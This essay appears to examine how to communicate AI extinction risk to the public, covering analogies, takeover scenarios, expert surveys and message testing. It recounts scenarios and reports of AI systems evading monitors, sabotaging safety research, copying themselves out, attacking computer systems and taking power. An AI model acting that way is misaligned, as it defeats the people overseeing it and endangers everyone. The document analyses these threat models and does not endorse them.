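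They spend the most effort explaining why an AI would have goals that nobody wanted, and their main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people only to pass on their genes, yet people want food, sex, status and much else, and have invented contraception. No observer could have predicted this from the training target alone. They expect the same of AI, so a company that trains a system to follow instructions may end up with one that wants something only loosely connected with following instructions. The comparison makes misalignment seem ordinary, but it also suggests that AI developers are as blind as evolution, when in fact they can examine what they have made and retrain it, at least until it is too powerful to correct.

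*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, with endorsements from the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Reviewers disagreed sharply. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year and said the only question that mattered was whether its claim was correct. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the book.

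Several reviewers who were open to the message disliked the devices meant to make it vivid. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but found it "such a chore to read". Quirk thought the case was solid but the parables were goofy and sometimes "cringey". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, judged the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. All of these reviewers already knew the subject, though. Collier pointed out that the book was for people who had never followed these debates, and said she couldn't guess whether it would convince them.

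Blunt claims can also hurt a speaker's credibility if they prove wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". That is true, but a listener with no way to judge the argument may reasonably rely on the speaker's track record.

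MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It reported that strangers seemed more aware of the issue and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. In the same appeal, it said the staff it still needed included someone to measure which arguments work. Alexander has a better anecdote, about a very long Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky had written some fifteen years earlier to interest people in clear thinking. Alexander had gently suggested to him that this was a poor use of his time, but hundreds of thousands of people read it. Alexander still meets MIT students working on AI safety who admit in private that the fan fiction led them to the work, though they credit their advisers in public.

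### Paperclips, ants, gorillas and workers

People who have just heard that AI might kill everyone usually ask how, or why it would want to. Speakers tend to answer with one of four comparisons. Each makes part of the argument easy to grasp but can also leave listeners with a belief the speaker didn't intend.

In the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, including people, listeners can't blame the deaths on an evil goal, because the AI doesn't have one. The story is also a memorable way to convey that a highly intelligent machine could still have a stupid goal.

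Unfortunately, the paperclip maximizer sounds like a story about a badly worded order. People imagine a factory owner who forgot to add "and don't hurt anyone", and conclude that the solution is a better instruction. Or they object that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would know what the owner meant. It would, but the worry is that training has given it some other goal, so it could know what people want and have no reason to provide it. Yudkowsky, who has complained about the factory version, had in mind a system that ends up valuing some pointless arrangement of matter that nobody asked for, such as molecules shaped like paperclips.

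Yudkowsky and Soares repair this in their book with a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged in conversation. In the simplest version, which the authors call unrealistically simple, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat to it with constant delight. Then they add complications:

- Mink prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones, so it kills the humans and builds its own.
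- Certain strings of gibberish excite it more than conversation does, much as opioids affect people more strongly than ordinary pleasures, so it spends eternity receiving gibberish.
- Mink turns out to like angry partners better than happy ones, for no reason anyone could have foreseen.

The mink example shows more accurately than the paperclip example how training could go wrong. But it takes several minutes to explain, and its cages suggest a cruel machine, an idea the paperclip example avoids.

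Hawking's example of ants drowned by a hydroelectric scheme that nobody built to hurt them is the quickest way to explain harm without malice. It also conveys how little the weaker party's wishes might count. But ants are still doing very well after thousands of years of human building. Biologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or some 2.5 million for every person. Taken literally, the comparison implies that AI would destroy some towns and leave most of humanity alone. To explain extinction, a speaker has to add that the AI's industry would keep growing until it used most of the land or sunlight.

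The ant analogy may also wrongly suggest that people would be too unimportant for an AI to pay attention to. Ants cannot switch off a person or build a rival to one, but people could do both to an AI, so on the argument's own terms it would have reason to deal with them early.

Gorillas are closer to our position. They are stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions in which they have no say. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and others call it the second species argument, because AI would make humanity the second most capable species on Earth. The gorilla comparison is the best of the four for explaining loss of control, since it shows how a species could survive while others make every important decision about its future.

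But the gorilla comparison can also be reassuring. There are only about a thousand mountain gorillas, but their numbers have been rising because people work to protect them. A listener could conclude that AI would protect humans in a similar way. The word "species" causes a different problem, because it suggests an animal that evolved to compete for territory. An AI might compete for resources, but calling it a species assumes this without arguing for it. Elephants are cleverer than beetles but never dominated them, so cleverness alone doesn't decide who ends up in charge.

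Yudkowsky and Soares use a parable to answer people who demand to know exactly how a mind in a computer could harm them. Two million years ago, a group of gods is playing a game in which each sponsors a form of life, and the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The others are baffled, because his apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god can't see where in the animal's metabolism the rocket fuel will come from. No one could have deduced rockets from looking at an ape. However, the audience already knows that the hominids won, and a parable about a clever animal that died out would be just as easy to write.

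Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues from the number of AI workers instead. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that a company builds an AI that can do whatever a remote worker can do, but nothing more advanced. Developing such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same computers to run many copies. If development took as much computing power as 300 million copies would use in a year, the company could run that many for a year. Using published estimates of the computing power needed for development and for each copy, and assuming that the system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that the company could run several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age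 population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

This is the least exotic of the comparisons, because the listener only has to imagine what several hundred million skilled people could do if they worked together against everyone else, rather than a mind beyond human understanding. Karnofsky suggests thinking of them as hostile humans on another planet with an internet connection. He also answers the usual objections. AIs without bodies could recruit human allies or operate machinery remotely. Spreading AI among many companies and governments wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another. There would probably be warning signs, but civil wars have those too and still break out quickly once the rebels see they could win.

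He openly assumes that, "for some weird reason", the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he puts off the question of why they would. A listener who remembers only the numbers will miss this assumption. Picturing the AIs as a workforce may also suggest the wrong motive, because when workers rise up in stories, as the robots do in *R.U.R.*, it is usually because someone has mistreated them. The picture also makes cooperation among AIs look easier than it may be. Copies of one system might cooperate better than any human army, but they might not, and systems from rival companies could have quite different goals.

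### A scenario with dates: *AI 2027*

None of these comparisons gives a date or names the people who make the decisions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 until 2030, in some periods month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI after a public falling-out. In 2021 he published a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date might have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

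In the new scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals the company's best model and stays a few months behind. By late 2027 OpenBrain's systems are far better than people at every mental task and show signs of sabotaging the company's safety research. An employee leaks the evidence to The New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee chooses to keep racing. The AIs gradually take over the economy, fill it with robot factories and, in 2030, release a biological weapon that kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down, the company switches to a safer design, and humanity survives, with some luck.

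The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Charts beside the text track quantities such as computing power and revenue, and long research supplements explain the forecasts. Alexander rewrote the prose without pay, and the authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

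Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the reasons for it in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. Many people had said that an AI takeover was possible, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. He thought a scenario felt more real than an abstract argument and that readers were more likely to finish it. It also gave critics something definite to disagree with. He and his co-writers wrote two endings partly so that they wouldn't seem more certain of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in a few months, but they couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic.

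Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland said he would have given a reception that large about a one-in-ten chance. Vice President Vance read the scenario too. When an interviewer asked whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was pleased that Vance was engaging with the real issue, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on racing. The scenario supports either reading, since the race leads to everyone's death and China is always just behind.

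Because the scenario made so many specific claims, the AI Futures Project could grade its own predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI's score on a standard programming test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project now puts the gap at two months or less.

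Their forecasts for AI that matches people in every area moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier again by their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of their early doubters also changed their views. A team at the forecasting company FutureSearch had studied the authors' models before publication, concluded that progress would be slower, and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, one team member wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close to our reality".

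One disappointment for Lifland was the response to the prizes he and his coauthors had offered for alternative scenarios. They wanted to start an argument among rival visions of the future, but the entries were less exciting than he had hoped, and readers mostly argued about the year.

### When a detail is wrong

The trouble over the year shows the main objection to vivid accounts, which is that people mistake an illustration for a forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to overtake people. The year by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening was later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, because AI might arrive a little sooner than expected or much later. Few people make this distinction when they read a title, and journalists didn't. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI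 2027* lists the resulting errors, including an Inc headline that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although humanity lasts until 2030 in the scenario.

The ending is easy to misread as well. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at less than 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. So even if everything before it came true, the authors considered the story's most shocking event about as likely as not. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince. Many readers won't notice when they pass from one to the other. Detail makes this worse, because people often judge a specific story more probable than a vague one, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

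But detail can also make a sound warning look silly. Alexander makes this complaint about the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on a set of hard mathematics problems. Sable learns to think in a way its monitors can't follow and arranges for its plans to survive in the version the company releases to the public. It then steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and recruits people who believe it is their boyfriend. It releases a virus that seems like a light cold but, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve cancers. People give Sable enormous computing power to find cures, and eventually it no longer needs humanity.

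Alexander agrees with much of the book's argument, but he thinks every twist gives readers a chance to say "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". He especially dislikes the invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much cleverer, because it assumes what people with moderate views doubt. He prefers *AI 2027*, in which people gradually hand over the economy because it makes commercial sense. He worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that a takeover story is easier to believe when people hand over most of the control themselves.

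The two groups of authors answer the objection very differently. The AI Futures Project sees the details as the purpose of its account. Lifland thinks that vague claims are safer but that nobody can check them or build on them. His team gave Sable's counterparts a specific set of goals while believing it had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They had to choose something, and any single choice would have been unlikely to be right.

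Lifland thinks that, if anything, the scenario was too tame. An author who always picks the most likely next event will write a future with no surprises. To use the team's own example, suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass public unrest each have a 30% chance of disrupting AI development. A story built from likely events would include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about two in three. Lifland would have liked more wild events, but knew critics would use them to attack the scenario.

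Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, that their story "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they concede the objection almost completely, agreeing that every detail in a story about the future is a chance for it to be wrong. They add that the real future would sound even less believable, just as a true account of social media and obesity would have sounded absurd in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. They therefore made their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

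The details of the story can also change without changing its main point. The video series AI in Context retold the Sable story in about 40 minutes. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the retelling cut several plot points and made Sable more like existing AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably approve, because they say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one. They want readers to see that nearly all the paths lead to the same outcome.

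One story can show people who can't imagine any path to disaster that a coherent one exists, but whether other paths end the same way depends on the general argument. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their case "ultimately" depends on the first part of the book, where they make that argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, objects that the first part is also mostly parables and analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that it will depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A sceptic can write such a story and still disagree about which of those assumptions is unrealistic.

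## The case for precise and qualified claims

People who favour technical accounts would state those assumptions at the start and give some indication of how likely each one is, even to listeners with no training.

The best argument for qualified claims is that certainty is hard to defend and isn't needed to justify action. A speaker who says AI will kill everyone has to defend every step, so one good objection can discredit the whole warning. If the speaker instead puts the chance at 5%, they can concede many objections and still have a strong case for doing something. Most homeowners, for example, insure against fire even though the chance of one in any given year is well below 1%.

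Stating the odds may also protect a speaker's credibility when a prediction turns out wrong. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested this with weather forecasts in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012). Their volunteers decided whether to pay for salting the roads before a cold night. Some saw only the predicted temperature, while others also saw the probability of frost. Those who saw the probability made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more and lost less trust when a forecast was wrong. But the volunteers saw many forecasts and learned how each one turned out, and people can't get such repeated feedback on predictions of human extinction.

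### The argument one premise at a time

Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They divide the argument about power-seeking AI into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and release such systems.

Speakers often skip the last question, but a sceptical listener may well ask it first, since a company has strong commercial reasons not to kill its customers. Bales and colleagues answer that some developers may not believe in the danger, that competition rewards developers for moving quickly, and that a system could seem safe during development and become dangerous only after release.

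The argument can fail at several points, and the consequences depend on which premise gives way:

| Premise | Main doubt | What remains if the doubt is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will have goals | Engineers could build very capable systems without them | Danger from any systems that people do build with goals, or that acquire them in training |
| Power would help with those goals | This holds for a wide range of goals, but perhaps not for the ones AI will have | An argument that someone has to make again for each likely goal |
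| The goals will conflict with human welfare | Developers may train AI well, or a truly intelligent system may give up arbitrary goals | AI that gains great power and does little harm with it |
| AI could get enough power | Great intelligence may not be enough | Danger from large numbers of cooperating AIs, or from people handing over control |
| People will release it anyway | Catastrophe is bad for business, and governments can forbid it | Danger from reckless developers, and from systems that only seem safe |

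Some of these premises have more support than others. Someone who doubts that a single brilliant machine could outwit humanity still has to consider the other two routes to power. But if no AI system ever has goals, this argument fails at the premise in the first row, and only other dangers, such as human misuse, remain.

Bales and colleagues challenge the second row most strongly. Engineers don't pick goals at random from everything conceivable, so the argument depends on whether power would help with the goals that training actually produces. Speakers often make the broader claim that power helps with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues think defenders of the argument should pay more attention to this difference, as should some of its critics, who also reason about randomly chosen goals.

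A careful speaker can also give up part of a premise. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its improved successor. If he is right, most AIs wouldn't seek self-improvement, but they would still seek resources. Similarly, the argument doesn't need the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI able to do AI research would set off a burst of rapid improvement. Bales and colleagues think neither side has made a fully convincing case for or against it. If the hypothesis is false, people probably have more time, but a slowly developed AI could still seek power.

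### Rewriting a popular sentence

People tend to remember the food-and-energy explanation as something like "Any advanced AI will want all the energy," but four of those words are inaccurate or misleading. "Any" is false, because an AI with an easily satisfied goal wouldn't need much energy. "Will" turns an argument into a prediction. "Want" suggests a craving, when the energy is only a means to something else. "All" leaves out the resources needed to collect it.

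A version that a speaker could defend would be:

> If more energy would always help an AI reach its goal, and the AI gives no weight to human welfare and is too powerful for people to stop, it has a reason to take the energy people live on whenever doing so would help that goal more than hinder it.

This version is six times as long, and people are less likely to repeat it. It also sounds less urgent, because a listener can hope that one of the conditions won't hold. But a sceptic can't refute it by describing a harmless AI, and it suggests remedies other than never building advanced AI, which is the only one the short sentence suggests. Engineers can work on the AI's goal and its concern for human welfare, and governments can try to make sure that no AI becomes too powerful to stop.

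A compromise might be to say, "A powerful AI that could always use more energy, and didn't care about people, would have a reason to take ours." In 21 words, this keeps the conditions that people most often drop.

### Why added detail persuades

The long version may convince people less than a good story does, even though it claims less. Part of the reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than a vague one. In fact, two events together are never more probable than either one, because each happens whenever both do.

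Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In a 1982 experiment, they asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by providing a reason for it, but it also added another event that had to happen.

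Stories of AI takeover add many such things. Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened:

1. A company trains an AI with a goal that nobody intended (80%).
2. The company's tests miss it (64% for the story so far).
3. The AI copies itself to computers outside the company (51%).
4. It gains money and helpers without anyone catching it (41%).
5. People notice too late to stop it (33%).

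Each of the five steps sounds likely at 80%, yet at least one step is about twice as likely to fail as the whole story is to come true. Adding a sixth detail at 80%, such as the weapon the AI uses, would lower the story's probability from 33% to 26%.

The same arithmetic can also lead people to underestimate the danger. A low probability for one story doesn't imply a low probability of disaster, because disaster could happen in other ways, even if nearly all of them require an AI with bad goals. A speaker who tells one story should therefore give two probabilities, one for the story and a higher one for disaster overall.

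### Where the 5% comes from

The most quoted probability in this debate is 5%, from a series of surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts. It goes back to 2016, when, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts, the median researcher gave 5% to an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The version people usually quote now is from 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and put the question in four ways:

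| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of AI that outperforms people is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

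The means are higher than the medians because a few large answers pull them up. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the second row. Neither figure shows how much the surveyed researchers disagreed. The middle 90% of their answers to the second-row question ran from 0% to 70%.

The last row looks like the conjunction fallacy among experts. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, as researchers had in 2022. Each person saw only one of the last three versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe.

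Writers citing the same survey of AI researchers can pick whichever figure suits them. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reports the median as a flat "5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean, 14.4%, and labels it "extinction risk". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. BroBible's version is the most misleading, because it attributes a single estimate to more than 1,500 researchers who disagreed widely. BroBible and *The AI Risk Spectrum* also leave out disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* warns that this can mislead, since some respondents evidently had other disasters in mind and literal extinction may make up only a small share of the 5%.

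Critics think the survey inflates the danger, a charge made in the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, and frightened ones may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a small number of very worried people could raise.

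People who answer 5% may also not mean it exactly. In an experiment discussed by AI Impacts, people read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have replicated this result, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Still, the experiment is a reason to treat 5% as a rough expression of concern rather than a measurement.

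Some AI experts have not studied the argument for existential risk that they are judging. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship. Even so, a speaker who uses the term with the public should explain it.

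### Newer numbers

Newer surveys report higher figures, mostly because their questions and respondents differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure among the top five risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Quoting 21.5% next to the older 5% therefore compares very different events.

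Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress. The figure describes people who go to talks about AI risk and should not be presented as expert opinion.

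Members of the public may now ask a chatbot about the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers probably reflect what people have written, including the surveys, so a user may come away believing in an expert consensus that doesn't exist.

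Even an accurate number can reassure one listener and alarm another, depending on how it is worded. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, patients, students and doctors chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers described the treatment results in terms of survival, 18% chose radiation. When they described the same results in terms of deaths, which made the risk of dying in surgery more obvious, 44% did. A speaker can reduce this effect by saying that a 5% chance of catastrophe is also a 95% chance of avoiding it, and that 5% is still far more risk than engineers accept for a bridge.

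### How an official report puts it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best-known example of careful institutional wording, and it contains no headline number. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". They note that some experts take outcomes as severe as extinction seriously, and that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly".

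They then set out three conditions that would all have to hold: AI would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but were improving in relevant areas. Stating the limit and the trend together makes it hard for a reader to take away only one.

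The three conditions proved useful within months, because the earlier report had separated them and Yoshua Bengio could therefore say exactly what had changed. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

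The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up and Bengio co-chairs, does not predict severe loss of control in its brief, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Speakers could do the same, since listeners easily mistake "we don't know" for "probably not".

Journalists understandably preferred the most vivid line in the same press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which Wright (2026) used for the headline of *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*. Bengio was blunter when he spoke in his own name. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He evidently thinks that a report and a speech need different language,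 and a speaker can be more direct when there is a careful report to point to.

### Whether people hear caution as doubt

Research on communicating uncertainty only partly supports the usual objection to qualified claims, which is that people ignore them or hear them as an admission that the experts don't know.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, some with a numerical range and some with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal.

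Vague words can mislead readers even when scientists are confident. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret phrases from United Nations climate reports, such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), they found that people took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Adding the numbers beside the words helped. "Varies greatly" is a poor choice for a similar reason, because it could describe an even split among experts or a handful of dissenters.

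In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty. Giving a range of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but telling people that scientists disagree tended to reduce trust or belief. This is the least favorable finding for technical accounts of AI risk, because an honest account has to report that experts disagree. None of the experiments concerned human extinction, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

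A speaker can at least report the disagreement in numbers: "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, and about one in twenty put it at 70% or more." This is more informative than "experts disagree" or "experts say 5%". However, in one experiment, an appeal to expert opinion persuaded people least.

People also drop qualifications when they repeat a claim, and "or disempowerment" was gone by the time the claim reached BroBible. A condition in the same sentence as the claim will probably survive better than a caveat three paragraphs later, because people have to rewrite the sentence to leave it out.

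## The case for beginning with jobs, children and other familiar harms

Both blunt and careful speakers tend to open with extinction. A third group thinks this loses most listeners in the first sentence, and would start instead with AI harms that people already know about.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They think logic and expert opinion support the warnings about existential risk, and they want governments to act on them. But they complain that years of prominent warnings have not produced a public movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but they have stayed very low.

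### Three psychological barriers

The authors start with the fear of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people so anxious that they avoid or reject the reminders and cling harder to what they already believe. On this account, a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention because it is bold, but most people then dismiss it. They suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

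This is probably the weakest of the three barriers. The theory behind it is in some doubt, because the Many Labs 4 project reported in 2022 that 21 laboratories had repeated a well-known terror management experiment and failed to find the effect. The paper's own best example also counts against this barrier. In August 2025 newspapers reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Although the story was a painful reminder of death, especially for parents, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose with them.

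There is also a little direct evidence that people will listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard talk on AI risk, and that people who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. The whole exercise took them about three minutes, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards, while 2% said they were less. But the Harvard audience had chosen to come, and Wilson had no control group and recruited 20 of the 100 from friends and family. Reporting more concern after a three-minute exercise also falls far short of joining a campaign, and Trippenbach and colleagues care about mobilisation.

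Their next barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story, a ruler agrees to pay one grain for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after it. After half the board he owes about four billion grains, a couple of hundred tonnes at most, which a rich ruler could supply. The second half multiplies the debt by another four billion. Highly educated people make this mistake too, even when they know about it. If AI speeds up AI research, its abilities might grow in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues think this mistake is why the scenario *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many readers and is easy to dismiss.

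The food-and-energy explanation has the same difficulty, because nearly all the damage in it comes from the last few doublings. But this seems easier to overcome than a fear of death. A speaker can list each doubling with its date, so the audience doesn't have to imagine the curve.

Finally, people engage weakly with anything that has no link to themselves. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. They established it in studies of memory, where people recall a word better after being asked whether it describes them. Trippenbach and colleagues extend the effect from memory to motivation. Almost anyone can imagine losing a job or fearing for a child, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover.

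*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, since it affected public opinion about a danger that also threatened everyone. The authors answer that millions of viewers still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That's a good answer, and it also implies that warnings about AI would work better once something comparable had happened with AI, even on a small scale.

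The authors call their use of these theories "inferential" because they have no experiments showing that any of the three barriers operates when people hear about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder who shares their conclusion, attributes a different third barrier to them. In the post's version, a story that moves people needs someone to rescue, and extinction leaves nobody. This is about as plausible as the original, and it's hard to choose between them without experiments.

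### What 1,063 Americans picked

The authors did test messages in an experiment. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people across the United States to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling.

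| Theme | How its messages did | Where they did better, or best |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst | Ages 35 to 44 |
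| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The paper's summary describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results some groups put it second from last and the youngest adults put it fourth.

Pollsters call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage is that people have to choose between messages. If asked to rate each one out of ten, many would give everything an eight. Each message also came up about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 is probably reliable.

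But best-worst scaling measures only relative preference. A respondent who finds none of the messages persuasive still has to call one of them the most compelling. If the jobs messages would lead 2% of people to sign a petition and the extinction messages 1%, the ranking could be the same as if the figures were 60% and 30%. The respondents were also guessing about their own behaviour. Nobody gave them a petition to sign or checked whether a message had changed what they believed about AI.

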